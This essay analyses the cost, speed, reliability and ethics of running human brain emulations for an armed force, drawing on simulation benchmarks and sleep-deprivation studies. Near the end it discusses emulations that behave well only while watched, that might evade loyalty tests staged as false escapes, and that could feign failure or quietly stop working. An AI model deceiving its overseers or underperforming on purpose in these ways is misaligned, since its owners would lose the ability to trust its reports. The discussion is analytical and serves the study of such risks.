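| Base case at $2 per chip-hour | 20,000 | 1 | $350 million | $120,000 |
| Base case at $2.95 | 20,000 | 1 | $517 million | $177,000 |
| Ten times slower, at $2.95 | 20,000 | 0.1 | $517 million | $1.77 million |
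| No connections deleted, at $2.95 | 44,000 | 1 | $1.1 billion | $389,000 |
| 500 compartments per neuron, at $2.95 | 230,000 | 1 | $5.9 billion | $2.0 million |

At a tenth of human speed, the state would pay the same rent for only 292 accepted hours a year, or about seven working weeks. It couldn't save money by returning some of the chips, because it would need all of them to hold the model. At 1/120 of human speed, the speed of the 2024 Fudan simulation, an accepted hour would cost about $21 million. djbinder thinks 20,000 chips might run an emulation at up to five times human speed, which would cut the cost to about $35,000. That is still far more than the roughly $200 djbinder assumes for an hour of a senior human expert's time.

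The usable fraction matters less than speed, because it can't rise above one. If staff restarted a frozen emulation from a well-rested snapshot for each short task, it would never need to sleep, so its usable fraction might be close to one and an hour of its work might cost about $59,000. For an emulation that learns, the usable fraction could easily be below one third. If its owners had to reject half of its work, each accepted hour would cost twice as much.

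Newer chips would lower the cost only if they held more data per dollar of rent, because memory determines how many chips the base case needs. EconoTimes put the rent for Nvidia's B300 at $10.85 an hour, so each one would have to hold nearly 300 gigabytes to match the H100 in memory per dollar.

An armed force might buy its own chips for secrecy, but market rent would still be a rough guide to the cost, because it is what the chips could earn doing something else. The rent doesn't cover the staff who look after the emulation or check its work. Simulating the emulation's surroundings would add very little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing input for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which perhaps a dozen chips could perform.

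### The cost of getting the first emulation

A state would need an emulation to run before it could pay for any of these hours. In Schons's optimistic estimate, the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and be finished by the late 2040s. He assumes that researchers will first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, probably for around $100 million, and then a mouse for about $1 billion in the 2030s. He thinks the human project could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, which would raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars and possibly delay completion until near the end of the century.

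Scanning could use up the whole budget. djbinder calculates that today's fast electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain and would cost around $100 billion. The best current method for swelling tissue and imaging it with light would need about 900,000 machine-years. Faster light microscopes could reduce that to 16,000 machine-years and the cost to about $4 billion, but their images aren't yet sharp enough to trace every connection, so the $4 billion estimate assumes that engineers will manage to combine the speed of these microscopes with the resolution of the slower method.

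The images would also take up a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such data 128-fold without harming the tracing. Even after similar compression, djbinder estimates that the images of a human brain would fill about 10 exabytes (10 billion gigabytes) and that the hardware to store them would cost $100 million to $500 million.

People could never correct the tracing of a whole human brain by hand. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours fixing the software's mistakes in each neuron they checked. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, which would cost $3 trillion even at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced workers. They describe a new AI system, PATHFINDER, that made correction 84 times faster on one high-quality set of images. If it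 worked equally well on a human brain, correction would still cost about $36 billion. Schons expects software to take over nearly all of this work in the coming years, and his estimates depend on that.

The cost of working out the update rules is even harder to predict. Researchers can't watch the same connections change over several days at full resolution, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. djbinder suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, preserving them at set times and measuring what changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature, however much money the project has. Most of the cost would probably be paid only once, because people seem to differ more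 in their wiring than in the rules that change it.

It isn't clear whether Schons's tens of billions include this work. djbinder thinks Schons has a frozen emulation in mind, but Schons lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out another expense, the computing needed to adjust the model until it matches experimental data, because they found no reliable way to estimate it.

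Failed attempts would add to the cost. If a team discovers after a destructive scan that it should have recorded another protein, it has to start again with a different brain. Extrapolating from mice at today's equipment prices, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one. If the later maps cost $30 billion each and only the third brain produced a working emulation, mapping alone would cost $160 billion. His estimate of tens of billions for the whole project therefore requires mapping to become much cheaper by the 2040s, and probably to succeed within a few attempts. Testing the whole process on mice first would make failure less likely, but some problems might appear only in human brains.

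Advanced AI might change the schedule more than the cost. djbinder estimates that superhuman AI with about $10 billion of equipment could produce a human emulation in six months at best, and more probably in over a year. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process so dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions.

Development costs could easily exceed the rent. Suppose a state spends $30 billion on development and gets one emulation, which works at human speed for ten years. Spread over 29,200 accepted hours, the development cost comes to about $1 million an hour, nearly six times the rent in the base case. At a tenth of human speed, it would be about $10 million an hour. The state could reduce the hourly development cost by running several copies, if the emulation could be copied.

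## How slow would the first emulations be, and for how long?

Even at human speed, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost far more per hour than a living expert, and the first emulations may be much slower. The measured speed of large brain simulations is the best available evidence of how slow they might be.

### What large simulations have achieved

The best-documented run at human scale is Fudan University's. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. A second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 firings a second, and 119 seconds at 30. The figure of 1/120 of human speed comes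 from the highest firing rate.

The model was simple even by the standards of level 4. Its connections had fixed strengths, so it could not learn, and its signals arrived without the delays of real nerve fibres. It also ran in steps of one millisecond. Compared with much finer steps, this changed the neurons' voltages by about 5% over one second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. The team considered that acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but an emulation would have to think for hours.

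Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a smaller brain in more detail. They modelled a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, which puts the model at level 5. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, according to GeekWire (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The mouse model had no plasticity or neuromodulators, and only a rough version of the senses.

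The human cortex has 21 billion neurons, about 2,100 times as many as the model. If Fugaku could hold a human cortex at this level of detail, and speed fell in proportion to the number of neurons, the simulation would run about 67,000 times slower than real time, taking nearly 19 hours to simulate one second of thought.

The largest simulation by number of connections dates from September 2026. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) of the Chinese machine LineShine. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper does not state how much brain activity this covered, so the speed cannot be calculated from it. If the run covered ten seconds of activity, it was about 290 times slower than real time, and if it covered one second, about 2,900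 times.

CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that an emulation of a real person could not. Its wiring is random within limits set by brain scans, so the program can regenerate connections from a formula as needed. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. A particular expert's connections would come from a scan, and the computer would have to store them.

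The table adds some earlier results from a survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the Fudan platform. It also adds a model of a macaque monkey's visual cortex from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025).

| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
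|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics chips | 15 |
| Mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 |
| Large network | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | K computer | 2,481 |
| Larger network, wired by distance | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer | 322 |
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65–119 |
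| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

These figures don't give a reliable rate of progress, because the teams changed the neurons, the wiring and the length of each time step as well as the hardware. The macaque model is perhaps the most discouraging, because it ran 15 times slower than a monkey's brain even though it has only about a twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, all of them simple.

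### Why communication limits speed

A neuron sends its signals to thousands of others, many of them on other chips. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, sends out a list of those that fired, and waits for the lists it needs from the others, so the slowest chip or link holds up the rest. Golosio and colleagues identify this communication between chips as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons. It matters less when each neuron has hundreds of compartments, because the chips then do much more arithmetic between messages.

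In CerebroSim, the average message is only 357 bytes, but a typical process has to send messages to about 19,000 others. Supercomputer links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this waste by bundling messages going the same way. Even so, CerebroSim sustained only about 1% of its nodes' theoretical arithmetic speed.

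The way the brain's regions are connected makes the traffic between chips worse. The Fudan team built an artificial brain in which each region connected to only two neighbours, and it ran much faster than a realistic one with the same number of neurons and connections. An emulation's builders can shorten the routes by moving neurons between chips, but simplifying the wiring would change the person being emulated.

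Adding hardware still helps, up to a point. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes for the whole-brain model, it ran about 3.8 times faster. A half-brain model gained much less from the largest number of nodes, because the processors finished their arithmetic and then had to wait for messages.

A human emulation on the estimated 20,000 chips could run at most about five times human speed. The estimate is based on updating the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at five times human speed each step can last only 20 microseconds (millionths of a second). Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them, leaving about 9 microseconds for connections and messages. At ten times human speed, a step would last 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates.

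With more chips, each would have fewer neurons to update, but messages would still take time to travel. A single hop between LineShine's nodes takes about one microsecond, which is as long as a whole simulation step would last at 100 times human speed. Signals in real nerve fibres also take time to arrive, and the simulation includes these delays. The average delay in CerebroSim is 76 steps, so most messages can travel while the processors work on something else. However, the shortest delay is one step, and messages with that delay must arrive in time for the next step.

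All of this describes what the hardware might allow. The Fudan simulation took between 65 and 119 milliseconds to compute each step. To run at human speed, an emulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have to compute each one at least 650 times faster. It would also have more complex neurons and far more connections. Newer chips would provide part of that speedup, and the rest would have to come from better software and networking. A billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum has run in real time, but the cerebellum's wiring is unusually regular. The base case of 20,000 chips at human speed is therefore optimistic about speed as well as memory.

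### What could a slow emulation do?

The elapsed time for a job is the hours of work divided by s × u, the same speed and usable fraction that determine its cost. The table gives elapsed times for some ordinary amounts of work.

| Work | At human speed | At 1/10 | At 1/120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 5 days |
| One simulated day | 1 day | 10 days | 120 days |
| 1,000 simulated hours | 6 weeks | 14 months | 13.7 years |
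| 1,000 accepted hours, if a third of the time is usable | 4 months | 3.4 years | 41 years |
| Four years of training | 4 years | 40 years | 480 years |

A living expert who works 40 hours a week works 1,000 hours in about six months. An emulation with a usable fraction of one third would need at least 1/15 of human speed to finish the same work within five years, and about a third of human speed to finish it within one year.

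A slow emulation would also fall behind events. At 1/120 speed, four months would pass in the world for each day it experienced, and a ten-minute conversation would take 20 hours. Staff could send it written questions and come back later for the answers, but they couldn't work alongside it.

A slow emulation is normally a poor substitute for the person it came from. Scanning a healthy expert would be a very bad decision, because the scan would kill someone who could have done the work 120 times faster. If the expert has already died, the state loses nothing by scanning the preserved brain, although it could still hire somebody else. The emulation would be most useful if the dead person knew something that nobody else did and could explain it briefly. An hour of recollection would take five days, which might be acceptable.

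Slowness also matters less for questions with no deadline, such as problems in pure mathematics. But armed forces have few questions that can wait for decades, and a faster worker who started years later might still finish first.

Researchers have more use for slow models than armed forces do. The Allen Institute says its simulated mouse cortex can be used for virtual experiments, such as tracking how a seizure spreads or how damage from Alzheimer's disease moves through a network. Such experiments may need only seconds of brain activity. At 1/120 of real-time speed, a team could run 100 versions of a human emulation for ten simulated seconds each, one after another, in about 33 hours. If the team could restore the same snapshot each time, it could change one detail per run and see the effect.

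The team would find it much harder to study anything that develops slowly. At 1/120 of real-time speed, a simulated week takes 2.3 years, so a fault that appears on the fifth simulated day would take 20 months to show up. The team might wait years to learn whether the emulation's memory works or its mind is stable.

### Would computing be the last obstacle?

The first emulations will be slow only if computing power is the last obstacle to building them. In that case, a team will probably start with one emulation on the biggest machine it can get, accept whatever speed that allows, and improve from there. But if the last missing piece is a scanner or a theory of how neurons change, there will be computing power to spare once it is found. The first emulation could then run at human speed or faster, and the state could run many more soon afterwards if it could copy them.

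This argument was first made about AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined claims that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg concluded, as Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) reports, that a rapid transition to superhuman AI would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early than if it came late. Salamon (2011) explains that a transition delayed by software could start fast, because by the time somebody has designed the software, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed.

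Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied similar reasoning to emulations. He generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each, he drew a required level of detail, centred on about level 5, and a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. He fitted curves to past improvements in computers to find when that budget would buy enough power. Serious research on scanning began at a random date within 30 years and took about a decade on average, while the time needed for the neuroscience varied much more widely. An emulation arrived when the last requirement did:

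T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In the scenarios that succeeded, the median date was 2064. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing, neuroscience was last in 51% and hardware in 32%. With a simple exponential trend, hardware was usually last and the median date was 2115. He warns that the percentages depend heavily on the model, and that many of its inputs are his own guesses.

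In the model, if hardware came last, $1 million would buy at most one emulation when the technology first arrived, and the first emulation could need a computer costing up to $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million would most often buy fewer than a thousand emulations, but in extreme cases it would buy billions. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those extreme cases, in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple.

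Sandberg's model requires the first emulation to run at human speed. As he notes, a project that accepted a slower one could succeed earlier, so slow emulations would appear in the years before the model's arrival date. The share of scenarios in which hardware is the last requirement to be met also looks too high now. Sandberg based the computing requirements on the 2008 figures, and the figure for level 5 is about 700 times higher than that for the more complex 2025 model. A state might also spend far more than $1 billion on computing. A million H100s would cost about $26 billion a year to rent at recent prices, and the next table shows what they could run.

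| What an emulation turns out to need | H100s for human speed | What a million H100s could run |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments per neuron, after all savings | 20,000 | 50 emulations at human speed |
| 500 compartments per neuron | 230,000 | 4 emulations at human speed |
| The 2008 estimate for level 5 | 150 million | One emulation at 1/150 |
| The 2008 estimate for level 6 | 150 billion | None, because it takes 12.5 million to hold one |

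If either of the first two rows is right, enough chips already exist, and computing won't be the last obstacle. If the third row is right, the first emulation might be about as slow as the Fudan simulation. The speed of the first emulations therefore depends mostly on how much detail a brain emulation needs, which is still unknown.

The teams with the biggest simulations say they are short of data. Feng and colleagues left learning out of CerebroSim because there was too little biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. Arkhipov told GeekWire that plasticity, neuromodulators and the senses all require much more data than anyone has. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, call existing models "severely data-constrained" and treat this as a more fundamental problem than hardware. This suggests that the neuroscience will be ready after the hardware, so the first emulations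 may not be slow for long, if at all.

The order also affects how much warning other states would get. If hardware came last, working emulations of small animals would show that the method worked years before anyone could afford a human one. Sandberg expects a breakthrough in neuroscience to be much more sudden, perhaps coming after outsiders had long since stopped paying attention.

### How quickly would a slow emulation improve?

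Sufficient computing power could still be the last requirement met for the first emulation, even if later ones needed much less, because the first may have to include details that turn out not to matter. Once a detailed emulation worked, the team could test simpler versions against it. They could merge some compartments or drop a chemical, give both versions the same inputs, and keep the change if the simpler one behaved just as well.

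If the team could cut the number of compartments per neuron from 500 to five, the same budget would pay for more than eleven emulations instead of one. The team could do this without better chips, but it would have to wait for test results. Tests lasting a few simulated seconds would finish quickly but might miss slow damage to memory or mood. Testing would speed up as the emulation did, so the first improvements would probably take longest.

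An emulation running at 1/120 of human speed would need about seven doublings to reach human speed, since 2^7 is 128, and about two more to reach five times human speed. If the speed that a given budget could buy doubled every two years, reaching human speed would take about 14 years. If pruning and better software cut the doubling time to six months, it would take about three and a half years. Memory and communication would have to improve along with arithmetic speed.

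A state that expected such progress might do better to wait before running the emulation. Suppose speed doubles every two years at constant rent, and staff can move the emulation to faster machines as they become available. A job of 1,000 simulated hours would then take about five years instead of almost 14, with most of the work done in the last two. If the state waited three years to start, it would finish only ten months later and would pay rent for about 2.8 years instead of five, saving about $1.1 billion in the base case.

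## What could an impaired or unstable emulation still do?

Faster chips would let an emulation answer sooner, but they wouldn't fix its impairments. An emulation that becomes confused after a week of subjective time would still do so on a faster machine, just sooner in real time. Whether it is still worth running depends on what has gone wrong, how long the problem takes to appear, and whether anyone can catch the mistakes before they do harm.

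### Where the defects would come from

A tracing error could delete part of a memory. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that manual checks on the wiring map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggest the reconstruction missed some connections. If connections store memories, such gaps could leave a human emulation with retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the scan. The harm would depend partly on where the gaps were, since a brain might tolerate a great many scattered evenly but lose a particular ability because of one badly cut section.

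Leaving out some of the brain's chemistry could do broader damage, because the interactions between neuromodulators and neurons affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to include all of these interactions for that reason. In 2008 scientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around 50 more transmitters. They expected the chemistry of the rest of the body to be easier to model, since it involves perhaps 2,500 compounds whose levels mostly change slowly.

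Programmers could also introduce faults that the original brain never had. If a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons start to fire in artificial synchrony. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation needed, so a team short of chips has a reason to accept long steps. The Fudan simulation used steps ten times longer than in the base case of 20,000 chips.

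Pooling data from many brains, as Schons expects the first builders to do, carries a different risk. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, whose settings start as averages over thousands of volunteers. Her thinking is barely coherent at first and later resembles dreaming or psychosis. Emma is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but the worry is reasonable because two people may store the same skill in different patterns of connections, and the average of the two may not work at all.

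The simulated body and its surroundings could impair the emulation even if the brain model were perfect. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study suggesting that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They distinguish an "adequate" environment, which gives the emulation enough input to function and be tested, from a "convincing" one, which it could hardly tell from reality. They think a person might adapt to an adequate one but would probably find it confining. A poor environment is the cheapest defect to prevent, since the dozen or so chips needed for a convincing one would rent for about $35 an hour, compared with $59,000 an hour for the brain.

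Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations might also develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature. Doctors would have no earlier cases to learn from, and the team might not recognise the first case as an illness.

### Would wrong update rules act like a drug?

One fairly hopeful argument is that slightly wrong update rules would affect an emulation much as long-term drug use affects a person. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is robust. Learning and mood are more sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Linssen and Koene give the genetic example of a common variant of the COMT gene associated with better working memory. The gene's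 protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, where more dopamine is associated with better memory.

If the comparison holds, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would still be recognisable as the original person, but with a different temperament and some trouble learning. An armed force could probably accept that, since it already employs people who take medication.

The comparison is probably too optimistic, because it draws on a biased sample. Doctors prescribe these drugs because most patients can function while taking them, and gene variants become common only if their carriers do reasonably well. A change to the brain's learning machinery that wrecked the mind would appear in neither group. A living brain also adapts to a drug, and the drug wears off when the patient stops taking it. An emulation could adapt to a wrong rule only if its builders had modelled the processes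 that let a brain adapt, and the error would remain until somebody found it.

Whether an error builds up matters a great deal. Suppose a wrong rule makes some connections 1% too strong. If other processes in the brain hold the excess at 1%, the emulation may be a little odd but stable. But if the rule strengthens them by another 1% every simulated day, they will be about 2.7 times their correct strength after 100 days. The two emulations would seem the same on the first day, so only a long run would reveal the difference.

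Even with correct rules, chaos would probably make an emulation diverge from its original. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that the gap could become very wide because the brain's random noise is "wild", meaning that extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts and one odd event can have effects that return unpredictably much later. Despite its title, the paper is about this divergence, not disobedience.

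For an armed force, this means that the original officer's record of loyalty and good sense becomes a worse guide to the emulation over time. The emulation need not become incompetent, since living people have the same noise in their brains and most can still do their jobs. Removing the noise to make the emulation more predictable could impair its learning. Shores cites research in which noise helped artificial neural networks to learn.

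### Evidence from exhausted soldiers

Nobody has observed an impaired emulation, so the closest evidence comes from people with impaired brains. Armed forces have studied such impairment in their own soldiers, mostly by depriving them of sleep.

Belenky, Penetar and colleagues report in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* that a person's useful mental work falls by 25% for every 24 hours awake. They measured useful work as speed multiplied by accuracy in volunteers who went 72 hours without sleep. The volunteers slowed down but mostly stayed accurate. An emulation impaired in this way would cost more per answer, but its answers would be no less trustworthy.

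Tired soldiers do much worse when a task is unpredictable. After 90 hours without sleep, soldiers could still shoot as tight a group at a fixed target as when rested. When targets popped up at random times and places, their performance fell below 10% of its normal level.

One experiment put five-person artillery teams from the US Army's 82nd Airborne Division through 36 hours of simulated operations. The teams had to plot targets, calculate how to aim the guns, and keep a map of the situation up to date. Their aiming calculations stayed accurate throughout, but after about 24 hours they stopped updating the map and preparing for planned targets. Early on, when the experimenters ordered fire on a hospital, the teams checked the map and questioned the order. Later they no longer knew what they were firing at, so they fired without hesitation.

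Belenky found something similar when he interviewed American soldiers after the 1991 Gulf War. One platoon had gone more than 48 hours with only brief, broken sleep when an Iraqi column ran into its line at night. American crews shot accurately but destroyed two of their own side's armoured vehicles. They thought they were firing forwards, but were firing along their own line. The soldiers inside the vehicles survived. The incident supports the artillery experiment but proves little by itself, because the sleep figures were self-reported and friendly fire also happens among rested troops.

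Simpler tests give mixed results. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* cites a study in which vigilance fell by 37% after 72 hours of US Navy SEAL training. But Erez, Lieberman and colleagues (2024), in *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, followed 28 Israeli soldiers through a 96-hour exercise and found no significant change in their average reaction time. The soldiers slept for only 12.7 hours during the exercise, and by hour 50 their sleepiness had risen from about 4 to about 8 on a ten-point scale. They could take as much caffeine as they liked, which might have helped. The test only required them to press a key when a signal appeared, so it would not have detected the artillery teams' problem.

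These percentages can't be used to predict how well a damaged emulation would perform. A tired soldier has a healthy brain that needs sleep. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes tests on 15 soldiers within two hours of their last exercise at the US Army's Ranger School, after 48 hours of rest, and again months later. Their scores improved over time, though only eight returned for the final tests. Rest would not restore a missing connection or correct a wrong rule in an emulation.

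In other ways the comparison is too harsh. Soldiers on exercise are often hungry and physically worn out as well as tired, and *The fog of war* predicts that their mental performance would decline even more in real combat. An emulation doing desk work would face none of this, and the staff running it could let it sleep whenever it needed to.

The artillery experiment shows that a mind can keep calculating correctly after it has lost track of what the calculations are for. An armed force that tested only an emulation's technical skill could miss this failure.

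### How small errors add up

A small fault matters more in a job with many steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability r, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all of them succeed is r^n.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

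An emulation that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 95%, it would do so about once in 170 attempts.

An unstable emulation's errors might come in clusters, which would change its odds of completing a long plan. Suppose half its days are good and half are bad, and it gets every step right on good days and 98% of steps right on bad days. Its average is still 99%, but if each plan takes a day, it will complete 57% of its 100-step plans. If staff could recognise the bad days, they could discard the work from those days and trust the rest.

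Checking along the way makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the emulation that gets each step right 95% of the time has to do 100 steps, and staff can check its work after every ten and make it repeat any block that contains an error. It will need about 167 steps on average. If they can only check the finished plan and must make it start again after any error, it will need almost 17,000.

An impaired emulation could still be useful where correct answers are easy to recognise. The right key turns an intercepted message into readable text, so a codebreaker that is wrong 19 times out of 20 might still be worth having if each attempt is quick. But nobody can check an emulation's opinion on whether an enemy is bluffing until the enemy acts. A commander in battle also can't go back and redo earlier decisions.

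Some answers are easy to check only if they are positive. If an emulated sonar analyst reports a submarine, the navy can send an aircraft to look, but to check a report that there is nothing there, it would have to search the whole area. Missing a submarine is also more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

The check also has to be accurate. Suppose 20% of an emulation's answers are right, and the check passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 28 will pass, and 8 of those will be wrong. Rejected work also costs money. If the owners accept only a fifth of what the emulation produces, each accepted hour in the base case costs $885,000 instead of $177,000.

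### How to test an emulation before trusting it

Linssen and Koene suggest testing the simulated neurons first. Testers could compare how often the neurons fire, and how closely they synchronise, with recordings from living brains. They could also run the model with shorter time steps or more precise numbers and see whether its behaviour changes. These checks would expose some faults before anyone asked the emulation a question. But an emulation could pass them and still think abnormally, because scientists can't generally read thoughts from patterns of firing.

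The next tests would be psychological. In the N-back, a standard memory test, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown a set number of letters earlier. Other tests measure planning, or how quickly someone notices that the rules of a game have changed. Testers could also ask about private memories and set problems from the expert's field.

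Linssen and Koene want these scores to match the original person's, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. An armed force would care more whether the emulation could do the work. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* reports an expert panel's list of the mental functions that military tasks depend on most. Attention and processing speed come first. The list also includes self-knowledge and understanding what other people are thinking, and these two are harder to test.

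Linssen and Koene see a case for testing an emulation immediately after the upload, before the experience of becoming one changes the person. Such a test would catch faults present from the start but miss gradual deterioration. A frozen emulation might do well on the N-back, which requires it to remember letters for only a few seconds. To find faults that develop slowly, testers would have to repeat the tests over a period at least as long as the intended job.

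They should also copy the artillery experiment and occasionally give the emulation an order that a sensible officer would question. They could mix old problems with known answers into its real work. If its scores on these began to fall, they could stop using it before it made a serious mistake.

Showing with 95% confidence that an emulation fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests in a row without a failure. If each test takes an hour at human speed, the chips for 300 tests would cost about $18 million. At a tenth of that speed, they would cost $177 million and the tests would take four months. The result would apply only to the kinds of situations tested. Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, and they note that nobody has agreed on which tests to use or what counts as a pass.

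Loyalty is harder to test than skill, because a disloyal emulation has a reason to behave well while it thinks people are watching. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that owns Emma repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, then watches what she does. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. An armed force with a convincing environment could also stage a false escape and watch the result. But if the emulation suspected a trick, its good behaviour would be very weak evidence of loyalty, and if it discovered one, it might stop trusting its owners.

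### Restarting before the mind deteriorates

If an emulation works well for a few days and then declines, its owners could restart it from a healthy snapshot before the decline begins, provided the hardware allows snapshots. It would lose everything it had learned since that snapshot.

Suppose an emulation is reliable for five days and spends the first day after each restart reading notes on the work so far. It has four days left for new work, so each accepted hour costs 25% more, or about $221,000 in the base case. If the job grows complicated enough to need three days of reading, only two days remain and an accepted hour costs about $443,000. Each restart would also return the emulation to the world knowledge it had on the day of the snapshot, so after two years the notes would have to cover two years of news as well.

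The owners could avoid some of this by saving a new snapshot whenever the emulation learned something important. But learning changes the connections, and each snapshot would preserve the harmful changes along with the useful ones. If a wrong rule makes some connections 1% stronger each day, ten snapshots taken five days apart will carry forward 50 days of damage and leave those connections 64% too strong. The team would need to test each new snapshot thoroughly and keep the old ones in case a fault appeared later.

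Restarting also raises a moral problem. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", such as being destroyed and then restored without their memories since the last backup, and that these don't seem as bad as ordinary death. Losing five days of memory once may be comparable to a bad concussion, but an emulation restarted every five days would lose that much 73 times a year and never experience a sixth day.

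Its owners would also have to decide what to tell it. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that for much office work Emma is most productive when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. A well-rested snapshot could have the same effect. Staff who told the emulation the truth each morning might upset it and lose some of the working day, but if they said nothing, they would be deceiving it to get more work done, which Bradley and Saad count as a wrong in itself.

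A badly damaged emulation might be unusable but wrong to delete. Sandberg believes flawed early scans could create brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. In the base case, keeping one running would cost $517 million a year. Storing it would be far cheaper, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable to do this and try to make a better version.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to creating such minds at all. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes him comparing the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists engineer with mental deficits for research. He adds that nobody would represent the machines on an ethics committee. A secret military programme would make that problem worse, because outsiders would not know the emulation existed.

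### Would the emulation cooperate?

An emulation that is able to do a job may still refuse, and it would have good reasons. Live Science's account of Sandberg's views compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The emulation would remember agreeing to the scan but might find life in a computer much worse than it had expected. It could not leave, its family might not know it existed, and its owners could read its memories, alter its mind or switch it off.

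Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's owners plausibly wrong her, including deception, constant surveillance, confinement and making her work without pay. They are mainly concerned with what people would owe such a mind, but several of these wrongs could also give an emulation reason to become hostile. In a talk that io9 reported, Sandberg warned that an emulation might have a life not worth living and be unable to express its wishes. If damage had impaired its speech or will to act, staff might mistake its suffering for laziness.

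Sandberg thinks people should treat emulations well even if they doubt that emulations feel anything. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals, and Sandberg told Live Science that a human emulation's suffering would be as bad as a human's. A government that rejected this view might still have a selfish reason to treat emulations well, since volunteers would be hard to find if stories of mistreatment got out.

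Having answers that are easy to check would only partly protect a state against an unwilling emulation. A codebreaker could not pass off a false key as a real one, but it could claim that it had not found the key, and its owners might never discover the lie. It could also stop working while the state kept paying $59,000 an hour for its chips.

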